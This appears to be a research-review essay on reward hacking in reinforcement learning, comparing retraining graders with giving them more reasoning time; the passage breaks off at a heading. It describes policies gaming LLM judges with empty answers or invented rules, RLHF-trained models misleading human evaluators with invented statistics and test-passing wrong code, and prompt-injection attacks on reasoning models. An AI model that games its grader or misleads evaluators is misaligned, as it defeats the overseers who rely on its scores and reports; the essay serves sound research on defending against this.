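Liu and colleagues' results suggest that developers shouldn't rely on test accuracy to choose a grader, even though a test takes minutes and a training run can take days. Adding rubrics to the direct grader clearly improved its score on the fixed test, to 89.7, the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it hacked it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader scored only 85.9, yet the policies trained with it continued to satisfy the judge until the end of training.

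Raychev and colleagues saw something similar while training a single grader. They saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader every 50 steps and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 was 79.2% accurate and trained a better policy than the version from step 300, which was 82.3% accurate. This was one experiment with one grader, so I wouldn't conclude that developers should stop training their graders early, but it suggests trying more than one version in a short policy run before committing to the most accurate. Gupta and Joshi also mention a checklist-based grader that is less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trains better policies.

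The likely reasons, given earlier, are that the policy's outputs drift away from the test examples and that training pushes the policy toward the grader mistakes that earn the most reward. A grader that misjudges 15% of ordinary pairs may therefore be safer than one that misjudges 10% but gives full marks to a made-up refusal.

Accuracy isn't worthless, however. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school maths problems with eight different graders, in 12 combinations. The graders saw the problem and the solution but no answer key, and gave their verdict without reasoning. More accurate graders were fooled less. These are the results for the smaller policy and the three graders from the Qwen2.5 family:

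| Grader | Accuracy at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% |
| 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |

Accuracy here is the probability that the grader scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Across all 12 combinations, the grader tended to be fooled less deeply in the end when its accuracy was higher (rank correlation −0.69). The interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, and may still be too narrow because the combinations share graders and policies.

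Wang measured accuracy on the policy's own solutions at the start of training, which is probably a better guide than accuracy on a general benchmark. A developer can easily do the same by sampling outputs from the policy, labeling a few hundred, and comparing graders on those.

Even so, a more accurate grader limited the damage without producing much benefit. None of the 12 combinations raised the policy's accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points. When Wang rewarded the larger policy with the true answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points. (The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even then, so its lack of progress can't be blamed on the graders.)

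### More computation with the same weights

Some experiments keep a grader's weights fixed and change only how it reaches a verdict. More thinking helps on ordinary comparisons. When Liu and colleagues had an off-the-shelf Qwen3-8B compare pairs of responses, turning on its reasoning raised its agreement with the gold-standard judge from 79.8% to 85.0%.

Some exploits seem like ones a grader could catch with a little more thinking. In one of Wang's examples, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter grader accepted this, though it could have found the mistake by adding the three numbers.

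But Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that asking a grader to redo the calculation wasn't enough. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about school maths, in a setup that suppressed their reasoning. The share of answers the models accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Stronger judges didn't solve the problem either. Combining verdicts from three model families under a strict rule still let through 55% of the wrong answers, so the exploit wasn't specific to one model.

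Zhou argues that a grader shown an answer tends to judge how plausible it looks. A reward that didn't anchor the grader on that answer kept the rate of wrongly accepted answers at zero throughout training. Extra computation may therefore be more useful for working out an answer independently than for rereading the policy's answer. This is hard to apply to an essay, which has no single answer to work out. Zhou also suppressed reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how a grader with a large thinking budget would have done.

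Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning and voting together in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They started from a failed training run in which the policy had stopped solving problems and wrote little except stock openings such as "Thought process:". The run's grader, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted about 90% of these empty responses, even though it had the correct answer to compare them with.

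The researchers then gave several graders ten responses with no content, such as a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", and asked for an immediate verdict. In a second test, they had four of the graders reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. The table shows the average percentage of empty responses accepted in each test.

| Grader | Open-ended questions (NaturalReasoning) | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (AIME) |
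|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62 → 35 | 88 → 96 | 54 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 → 24 | 13 → 88 | 4 → 4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 77 → 67 | 83 → 97 | 89 → 57 |
| Llama-3-8B | 83 → 48 | 79 → 78 | 82 → 8 |

Extra thinking time can make a grader harder or easier to fool, sometimes by a lot. Llama-3-8B became much harder to fool on competition maths, but Qwen2.5-7B, which had been fairly reliable on school maths, began to accept nearly nine in ten empty responses. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model and the subject, and advise caution.

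Reasoning can lead a grader to accept an empty answer if the grader solves the problem itself and compares its own solution, instead of the response, with the answer key. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes did this, and they suspect that other large models do too. The table fits this explanation reasonably well. On easy school problems, a grader that reasons will usually reach the right answer, find that it matches the key, and accept the response. On competition problems, it will often get a different answer and reject the response.

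More direct support for the idea comes from a test in which the researchers removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the answer key. The rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses to school maths problems fell from 88% to zero, with no extra reasoning. On open-ended questions, where a grader often needs the question to understand the answer, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

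These graders are old by current standards, and they weren't trained to reason at length. The test also changed reasoning and voting at the same time. I suspect reasoning caused most of the effect, both good and bad, because five verdicts from one model will usually share its mistakes. A modern reasoning grader might well do better on empty responses, which are a crude exploit. But in both this test and Liu and colleagues' experiment, the grader spent its thinking time on the wrong question. The failure was subtler in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the judge reasoned carefully from a rule that the policy had made up.

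New training data worked better against this exploit. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences that contained no solution, all labelled as wrong, to a set of 160,000 graded answers. A Qwen2.5-7B grader trained on this mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty responses across all five of their benchmarks. The original model accepted 12.6% with an immediate verdict and 40.4% with reasoning and voting. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training in grading, since a similar grader trained without the added sentences accepted only 1.1%. The added sentences mainly helped with the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. None of the test phrases appeared among the added sentences, but many were of the same kind, so the result shows that training can fix an exploit the developer already knows about.

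## Experiments that vary both training and inference compute

No published study appears to have retrained one copy of a grader on the policy's outputs, given another copy more compute per verdict, and compared the two using equal total compute. The best available evidence comes from grader experiments that match only part of that design, and from experiments that attack Go programs and reasoning models.

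The closest grader experiment is in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains policies with the same recipe and changes only the grader. One grader is a probe, a small classifier that typically reads a model's internal activations. It is built on Qwen3-1.7B and learned from 500 responses labelled by GPT-4o, at a cost of about $2.43. The other grader is Qwen3-8B, which generates its verdicts as text. On a set of science questions, the policy trained with the probe scored 0.643 and the policy trained with Qwen3-8B scored 0.594. The probe used 2.33 hours of computation, compared with 24.98 for Qwen3-8B.

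The apparent clear advantage of putting compute into training may have other causes. The probe had learned from GPT-4o, which also scored the final policies, and the two graders differ in size. The experiment also doesn't test retraining a grader during the run, because the probe's training ended before the run began.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) mathematically analyses a related choice between training a model on more examples and having it write more candidate answers, from which a reward model picks the best. Writing more candidates works better when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough. But retraining graders and giving them more thinking time are both meant to address the reward model's flaws during policy training, and this result assumes those flaws are small.

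### Go programs with more training and more search

KataGo, an open-source Go program, uses both training and inference compute. Training sets the weights of a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, the program also searches possible continuations. Its developers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines, so adding visits is like giving a fixed grader more thinking time. KataGo already plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits per move.

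In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained an attacker that won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, even though amateur players could beat the attacker. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly judged to be safe, and then captured the ring. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, about 2,400 times as many, the attacker still won 72% of games.

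In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this weakness through nine rounds of training. (Adv-RM, the method for hardening reward models, stopped after two.) In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against the attacker stopped improving. The attacker then trained against the improved program. After each round, KataGo at 256 visits won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained against, and at moderate levels of search it usually beat the earlier attackers too.

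The final program still lost to new attacks. The table shows how often several attackers won at two levels of search. The percentage after each attacker is its total training compute as a share of the program's. The last column is calculated from the two win rates and assumes that each doubling of search cuts the attacker's odds of winning by the same proportion.

| Program | Attacker | Wins with less search | Wins with more search | Cut in odds per doubling |
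|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | Original, 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 20% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack, 13% | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 33% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring attack, 9% | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 19% |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series, 26% | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 16% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker, under 5% | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 79% |

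The new attacker in the bottom row started from an early version of the 2022 attacker that hadn't yet learned the ring attack. It still discovered another version of that attack. People see only small differences between these rings and can defend against all of them in the same way, but the program had to learn to defend against each one almost from scratch.

The middle rows come from KataGo's official training run, whose developers also added known attacks to the training data. In February 2024, they added positions from the ring attack in the second row, and the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an older attacker for 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the new network, and the attacker won 75% of games. Retraining countered each known attack quickly and with little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding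 the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the program to resist them.

The bottom row suggests that retraining and search work well together. Extra search barely protected the original program, but it almost completely protected the retrained one from the new attacker. The row above it suggests otherwise. Against the last attacker in the series, each doubling of search cut the retrained program's odds of losing by 16%, slightly less than for the program with no adversarial training. Retraining therefore lowered that attacker's win rate without making extra search more effective against it.

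Part of the contrast may come from how long each attacker trained. The last attacker in the series had accumulated 7,337 GPU-days of training, while the new one stopped improving after 1,401. A second new attacker with 2,434 GPU-days also failed at high levels of search, so the protection was not trivial to overcome. But the results don't show whether more training or a better starting point would have overcome it.

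Tseng and colleagues propose a useful standard for judging such results. They compare how much extra search a program needs to beat an attacker with how much it needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Beating the strongest attackers took more search, which suggests a weakness that search doesn't correct efficiently. These results cover networks from mid-2024 or earlier. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger network that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024.

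### How grading differs from Go

The attackers trained against fixed versions of KataGo. A grader that stays fixed throughout a training run is in the same position, but a developer can update it whenever a new exploit appears. An attack that won 81% of games against the final Go program might have worked only until the next update. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while an attacker is still learning, but leave this to future work.

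The developer also has a narrower problem than defending a public Go program against every attack that anyone may later train. A grader used in one training run only has to withstand the attacks that the policy finds before the run ends, so facing a new attacker is a stricter test than most training runs would impose.

In other ways, Go is an unusually easy case for both remedies. The rules determine who won, so every game provides a correct label for retraining. The rules also help search, because if KataGo looks far enough ahead, it will reach the position in which it loses the ring. A grader that reasons longer about an essay, however, produces more of its own text and may never find the fault.

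An attacker that trains against an opponent that searches has to supply the compute for that opponent's moves as well as its own. Reaching similar results against the retrained KataGo took slightly more than four times as much compute at 1,024 visits as at 256. In policy training, the developer supplies the compute for the grader's thinking, and the policy automatically trains against whatever setting the developer has chosen. The fall from 81% to 4% may therefore exaggerate how much extra thinking would protect a grader, because some of the fall could reflect the extra compute needed to train an attacker against deeper search.

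A policy trained against a grader is in some respects a weaker opponent than the Go attackers, which could run KataGo's network inside their own search and were rewarded for beating it. The policy normally receives only its scores, and it can raise them by doing better work as well as by exploiting the grader's errors.

### Reasoning models under attack

Language models are a closer comparison than Go because their extra computation is written reasoning. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks. In a typical test, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a block of text the model was told to ignore. The attacker controlled that block and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by seven.

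For a given amount of effort by the attacker, more reasoning usually drove the attack's success rate towards zero. This was true when the attacker filled the block with examples of wrong answers, and when a language model revised its attack up to 25 times after seeing how earlier attempts had failed. It was also true in most tests with malicious instructions planted on a web page.

Longer reasoning was also harder for human attackers to defeat, although the improvement was uneven. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the next three, and 22.6 at the highest.

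Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. In an experiment by Zaremba and colleagues, an attacker rephrased a harmful question until the model provided relevant information. More reasoning made little difference because the attacker could remove the obvious bad intent and ask for something that the rules arguably allowed. The researchers compare the model to a judge, whose decisions can improve with more thinking time even though any loopholes in the law remain.

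A rubric that rewards padding has a loophole of this kind. The policy in Liu and colleagues' experiment went further by inventing a rule, which the gold-standard judge then carefully applied.

Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found prompts that made o1-mini think less, which made it easier to fool. At most settings, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, apparently because it had become stuck in unproductive loops. A developer who gives a grader more thinking time should therefore check how much it actually writes about the policy's outputs, and whether that changes during training.

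The most relevant of their attacks for policy training may be one that replaces ordinary words with numerical inputs and adjusts them by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly makes small changes in whichever direction helps the attack most. More reasoning still helped the defender in nearly all of these tests, but some of these inputs succeeded even at the highest levels of reasoning the researchers tried. Reinforcement learning can't adjust a grader's inputs so precisely, but it also improves an attack over many steps. Success against handwritten attacks is therefore weaker evidence of what a grader can withstand in a long training run than success against attacks that learn.

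The o1 models' prompts marked the text that they should ignore. A grader also lacks this advantage, because it has to read the policy's whole output and give credit for what is good in it.

### When the attacker can see the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated some of these tests with 12 open models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or adding the word "Wait" to prolong it. When they looked only at the final answers, longer reasoning usually made the models more robust. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

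The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the share of cases whose reasoning contained no trace of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20%. A longer text has more chances to include something harmful. If each token had a hypothetical one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, harmful content would appear in 1% of 100-token texts and 80% of 16,000-token texts.

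This reversal does not mean that longer reasoning produced worse answers. A model can write down a planted instruction to reject it, and Wu and colleagues note that attackers who plant instructions usually care only about the final output. In policy training, the final output is the verdict. Exposed reasoning causes harm when the attacker wants information in it, such as a secret key.

The result has limited relevance to grading because a policy doesn't normally receive the grader's reasoning. It could matter more if developers gave the policy the grader's written criticism as feedback, because the policy could then learn which considerations influence the grader. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

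Their experiment with tools is more relevant to graders that run code or search the web. They let models request actions in the middle of their reasoning and planted instructions to request unsafe ones. A Phi-4 reasoning model avoided unsafe requests in 100% of cases when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, but in only about 87% when the limit was 8,000. The models had no real tools and only wrote out the requests. Even so, a grader that acts while it reasons can do damage before it reaches a sound verdict, so developers should restrict what its tools can do.

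### Models with different amounts of adversarial training

Images were another weak point for longer reasoning. Altered pictures misled a version of o1 with vision 46% of the time, and still misled it 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) suggests a possible explanation, which is that inference compute protects a model better when its training data resembles the components of the attacked input. Reasoning can't correct a mistake if the model has misunderstood the input.

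In one example, they gave an altered photo of an American coot, a black water bird, to three image models and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify the bird from each model's description. The model with no adversarial training described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length. A model with some adversarial training described a black duck, and Claude answered "drake" both times. The model with the most adversarial training described a black bird that was possibly a duck, and Claude classified it correctly only when it reasoned at length.

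McDonald and colleagues then compared the same three models under a stronger attack, which adjusted an image step by step until the model gave a wrong answer chosen by the attacker, such as calling a football a cube. As a defence, they told the model to trust a sentence that correctly described the object, and repeated that sentence up to five times. The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed when it could make large changes to the image.

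| Adversarial training | No defence | Sentence once | Sentence five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Medium | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| High | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The full defence multiplied the number of steps by about 1.2, 1.4 and 2.5. If training and the defence had worked independently, the multiplier would have been roughly the same in each row. The increase supports the hypothesis that training makes the defence more effective.

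However, most of the gain came from adding the first copy of the sentence, which supplies the right answer as well as more text to process. Going from one copy to five tests the effect of extra computation more cleanly. It raised the number of steps by 3%, 15% and 24%, in the predicted order. But the averages cover only 12 attacks, and those in the bottom row have standard errors of eight to ten steps, so the 24% increase could easily be due to chance.

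Weakening the attack had an effect similar to more training. When the attacker could make only small changes to the image, the full defence added 8.4 steps for the model with medium adversarial training, compared with 2.5 under the stronger attack. This fits the hypothesis, because slightly altered images are closer to what the model had seen in training.

McDonald and colleagues also tested ordinary written reasoning on 200 altered images that other researchers had already prepared. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for the model with no adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the medium one, and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the high one. The gains are again in the predicted order, but the largest and smallest differ by only nine images. Size alone did not produce the benefit, since Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, which had no adversarial training, only went from 27.0% to 27.5%.

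InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, gained substantially from thousands of tokens of reasoning only after adversarial training of the part that processes images. Even then, some versions gained little. These versions had learned to resist the attacks at the expense of accuracy on normal images, and they already did well after almost no reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suspect that training had already provided most of the improvement that reasoning could have. If so, adversarial training and longer reasoning can substitute for each other as well as reinforce each other.

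The largest gap in the analogy is that altered pixels can prevent a model from seeing what is in a picture, while a grader can usually understand an exploit. The gold-standard judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment understood the made-up rule but had no reason to doubt it. The hypothesis carries over only if retraining can teach a grader such doubt and reasoning can then apply it to cases that differ from the training examples.

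### Whether the remedies multiply or replace each other

Suppose a grader catches an exploit by recognising that a feature of the output is suspicious and then following up the suspicion. Retraining makes the grader more likely to recognise the feature as suspicious, and thinking time makes it more likely to follow up. The chance of catching the exploit is then the product of these two probabilities.

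Alternatively, either route might be enough. A retrained grader may recognise an exploit at once, and one that hasn't been retrained may work out the fault by reasoning. The grader then misses the exploit only if both routes fail, so the chance of a miss is the product of the two chances of failure. The table uses the same invented numbers for both cases. Retraining raises the probability of recognising the exploit from 20% to 80%, and more thinking raises the probability of working out the fault from 40% to 80%.

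| Grader | Caught if both are needed | Caught if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original, little thinking | 8% | 52% |
| Original, more thinking | 16% | 84% |
| Retrained, little thinking | 32% | 88% |
| Retrained, more thinking | 64% | 96% |

In the first case, more thinking time adds 8 points before retraining and 32 after, so a developer who tested it only on the original grader would greatly underestimate how much it helps the retrained one. In the second case, it adds 32 points before retraining and only 8 after, so retraining the grader and also giving it more thinking time is probably wasteful.

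The effect on the policy can be more abrupt than one would expect from these percentages, because an exploit raises the policy's reward until its average bonus falls below the quality gap. Suppose an exploit has a bonus of 5, which the grader withdraws whenever it catches the exploit, and the quality gap is 3. If both remedies are needed, thinking alone reduces the average bonus to 4.2 and retraining alone reduces it to 3.4, so the policy still learns the exploit. Using both reduces it to 1.8, so the policy does not learn the exploit.

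Different exploits may well need different remedies. A grader needs no special training to catch a wrong sum, so more thinking time could be enough. Catching an invented rule may require both, since retraining can teach the grader that policies invent rules, and thinking time lets it check whether the user gave this one. Retraining alone may be enough to catch an empty response that begins with a stock phrase.

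Some ways of retraining a grader could also make extra thinking time less useful. *Budget Internalization* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning with a fixed limit on reasoning improves a model's accuracy within that limit but reduces its gains from a higher limit. The trained model can even do worse than the original when both have the higher limit. The experiments used models that solve problems, but a reasoning grader retrained in the same way could have the same weakness. Developers who want to combine retraining with more thinking time should test each new grader at several reasoning lengths.

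### How to test the remedies on a grader

A developer can run a first test with little compute, without training a policy. They can take exploits from an earlier run, pair each one with an honest answer to the same prompt, and retrain a copy of the grader on some of the pairs. The original grader and the retrained copy then each judge the remaining pairs twice, once with little reasoning and once with much more. The results fill in the four rows of the table above.

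If the test pairs contain the same exploit as the training pairs, the retrained grader may do so well that more thinking can't help. McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that more thinking will help most with exploits that are new but share components with the training examples. For instance, the developer could retrain the grader on refusals that cite made-up policies and test it on answers that add requirements the user never made. Both exploits depend on an invented rule. A third set of unrelated exploits, such as wrong sums, would show whether the benefit extends further.

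A full comparison requires separate training runs that use the same starting policy, prompts and grader:

- The grader stays fixed and uses little reasoning.
- The grader stays fixed and spends the whole extra budget on longer reasoning.
- The developer spends the whole extra budget on refreshes during the run.
- The developer spends half of the extra budget on each remedy.
- The developer buys the same number of labels as in the refresh run but uses them all before training starts.

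The last run shows whether fresh labels help more than the same number of early ones, which Wolf and colleagues' experiment did not settle. The refreshes could also be continuous, as in *CoRe* (2026), which keeps retraining a video generator's reward model on the generator's current samples.

The starting grader should already be trained to reason using a stronger judge's written reasoning, because Liu and colleagues found that graders without such training led to reward hacking. Each refresh should also include written reasoning. Otherwise the grader might lose some of its ability to reason, which would make refreshing look less effective than it is.

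*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the compute of a training run into writing outputs, updating the policy and scoring the outputs. To compare retraining the grader with giving it more thinking time at equal cost, a developer would also have to count the labels and the retraining. Suppose that a run needs 500,000 verdicts and the developer has $1,000 to spend. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens, the money would buy 2,000 more tokens of reasoning per verdict. At 10 cents per label, it would buy 10,000 labels, or fewer once the retraining is paid for.

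Every run should have the same number of policy updates. Wilhelm and Kao keep total compute fixed, so a compute-heavy grader leaves less for training the policy. That is sensible for their question, but here it would bias the result. A policy that trains for fewer steps has less time to find exploits, so the compute-heavy grader would look more robust than it is.

**Measuring the damage.** The tasks need a measure of quality that neither the grader nor the labeller influences, such as a hidden answer key. On maths problems, Wang chooses a score threshold at which the grader accepts 80% of correct answers at the start of training, and then tracks how many wrong answers pass it. The fooled fraction is

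(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F is the share of wrong answers that pass now and F₀ is the share that passed at the start. If the share rises from 20% to 60%, the fooled fraction is 50%. This measure shows both how soon a policy finds exploits and how far they spread. The developer would have to choose the threshold again after each refresh.

Accuracy during training can overstate how much a policy has learned. In one of Wang's settings, the policy's accuracy rose by 23 points in 50 steps when its answers were sampled randomly, but by only 3.5 points, which is within the range of chance, when it always chose the most probable next token. It had mostly become more consistent at giving answers it already favoured. Researchers making the comparison should report both kinds of accuracy on problems the policy hasn't trained on.

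The runs also need repeating. With one of Wang's graders and the same settings, the fooled fraction reached 50% at steps 51, 88 and 90 in three runs and did not reach it within 150 steps in a fourth. The runs should all start with the same grader, because the average fooled fraction late in training ranged from 37% to 85% among graders from different families with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

**Attacking the finished graders.** After the runs, the developer can freeze each grader and train a new attacker against it, with settings tuned to that grader. Reusing one attacker for all the graders would make the comparison unfair. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended game-playing or control agents against 432 attackers that differed only in their settings, and the strongest attackers for one defence were mostly not the strongest for another.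 The attacker should also train against the grader's full reasoning length, because the Go results show that an attacker can look harmless against a level of search it never learned to beat.

Unlike the training runs, this last test measures how robust a grader would be if the developer stopped updating it, so it leaves out the main advantage of a refresh. The quality of the trained policy is a better guide for a developer who plans to keep refreshing the grader, while the fresh attacker is more informative if the finished grader will be reused unchanged in later runs.

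The developer should also decide in advance how to measure whether each remedy makes the other more effective, because different measures can give different answers. If wrong answers pass 80% of the time with neither remedy, 60% with more thinking, 40% with retraining and 20% with both, then more thinking lowers the rate by 20 percentage points with or without retraining. By that measure, the effects simply add up. As a share of the errors, however, more thinking removes a quarter before retraining and half after it. The share is more useful to a developer who has already retrained the grader and wants to know how many of the remaining errors more thinking would remove.

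## Where the labels for retraining come from

Sampling or an attacker can bring an exploit to the labeller's attention, but retraining the grader removes the exploit only if the label is right. Even spending the whole budget on labels doesn't help with exploits that the labeller also overrates.

### What a label has to get right

Retraining fits the reward model to its labels. Suppose that a fraction p of the labels correctly rank an honest answer above an exploit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score lead for the honest answer that best fits those labels is

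log(p / (1 − p))

If 73% of the labels are right, the honest answer scores about one point higher than the exploit. If only 40% are right, the exploit scores 0.4 points higher, and ten times as many labels would only make that estimate more precise.

The policy learns whichever kind of output the grader scores higher, so noisy labels can still remove an exploit as long as most labels on that exploit are right. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because a labeller who is right 95% of the time may make nearly all their mistakes on one kind of output.

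A policy's outputs are also harder to label correctly than ordinary ones. The grader learns some of the labeller's mistakes from earlier labels, and training then favours outputs that benefit from those mistakes. By the time the grader is retrained, an unusually large share of the outputs that need labels are ones the labeller tends to get wrong.

A grader retrained on correct labels for one exploit can generalise to similar, unlabelled exploits, as may have happened with the hardened reward models of Bukharin and colleagues. But it still needs correct labels for the outputs it generalises from.

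### People under time pressure

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judge a policy's outputs before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes for each question. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

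| Task and training reward | Evaluators' errors | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were barely more correct. In the first row, the evaluators' final accuracy was below 50%, so retraining the reward model on their labels would have given it more wrong labels than right ones.

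The trained policies invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative. They also wrote tangled, wrong programs that passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while the starting model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds versus 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the policy's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

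Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models in the question task were never given the passage. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing answers.

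Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer base model and giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward hacking did not return, so the original result seems fragile.

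They didn't repeat the human study, which is still evidence that people in a hurry can misjudge outputs like these. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had only three minutes. Both studies suggest that labellers need access to the evidence and enough time to use it.

Other research found that fluent text can mislead people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), two models told to argue for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 and 17.5 percentage points compared with a control group. Policies can learn to mislead without such instructions. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while unverified claims and other misleading language became more common.

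Human labels are more useful when annotators have better tools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of having people check preference data for a reward model. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their checks raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good response needed, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and AI assistants. The 0.4-point gain could be chance, because the same annotators labelled a different set of data under each method, and reward models trained on those sets before the labelling already differed by up to 0.6 points.

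### Stronger models and probes

Developers can get labels from a stronger model instead, but it may miss evidence that isn't obvious from the text. Beigi and colleagues tested this with their 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all of which the reward model had scored highly. GPT-4 read the text and gave the genuine responses an average score of 0.78 and the exploits 0.34, a gap of 0.44. The gap was 0.68 for the Auditor, their probe of the reward model's activations.

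This is reasonable evidence that the activations contain useful information, but the comparison favored the Auditor. It had trained on exploits from the same attacker, and the genuine responses came from the pool that supplied its training examples, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. A gap between averages also doesn't measure accuracy. A judge that gave every genuine response 0.51 and every exploit 0.49 would separate them perfectly with a gap of only 0.02.

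A probe also needs good labels. In another test, the Auditor ranked a genuine response above an exploit 82% of the time, where chance is 50%. This fell to 58% when the Auditor was trained on randomly chosen examples instead of likely exploits, and policies trained with that version gamed the code tests 39.6% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the original.

Probes also work best on the kinds of exploit they were trained on. When Beigi and colleagues trained an Auditor on code gaming and tested it on the other two kinds of exploit they studied, or the reverse, its ranking accuracy was only 55% to 62%. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. It did little better than guessing on their own trained policy.

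### Disagreement and executable checks

When two reward models disagree about an output, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Disagreement is therefore more useful for deciding which outputs need a label from another source than for providing the label itself, except in the extreme cases that Bukharin and colleagues used.

A program that checks results can supply labels that don't depend on anyone's impression of the output. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used such labels to train a grader for agents that operate a computer through its screen. After the agent finishes, the grader decides what to inspect on the machine, and a second model inspects it. If the task was to add notes to every slide, finding one slide without notes is enough to show that the agent failed.

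Graders that had only a prompt, from a model with 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4, agreed with the program on 68% to 70% of cases, averaged over three benchmarks. After training on the program's labels, the 4-billion-parameter grader reached 74.1%, which shows that good labels can matter more than a grader's size. Using this grader as the reward had a modest effect on the agent, raising the share of tasks it solved within four attempts by 3.2 percentage points, or nine more tasks out of 280.

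Programs fail as labellers when they test too little. Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming policy for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. The policy learned to write programs that passed simple tests, including ones the evaluators made up. Factual checks have a similar limit, because an essay can be entirely true and still leave out what the reader most needs to know.

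### When the stronger judge is fooled too

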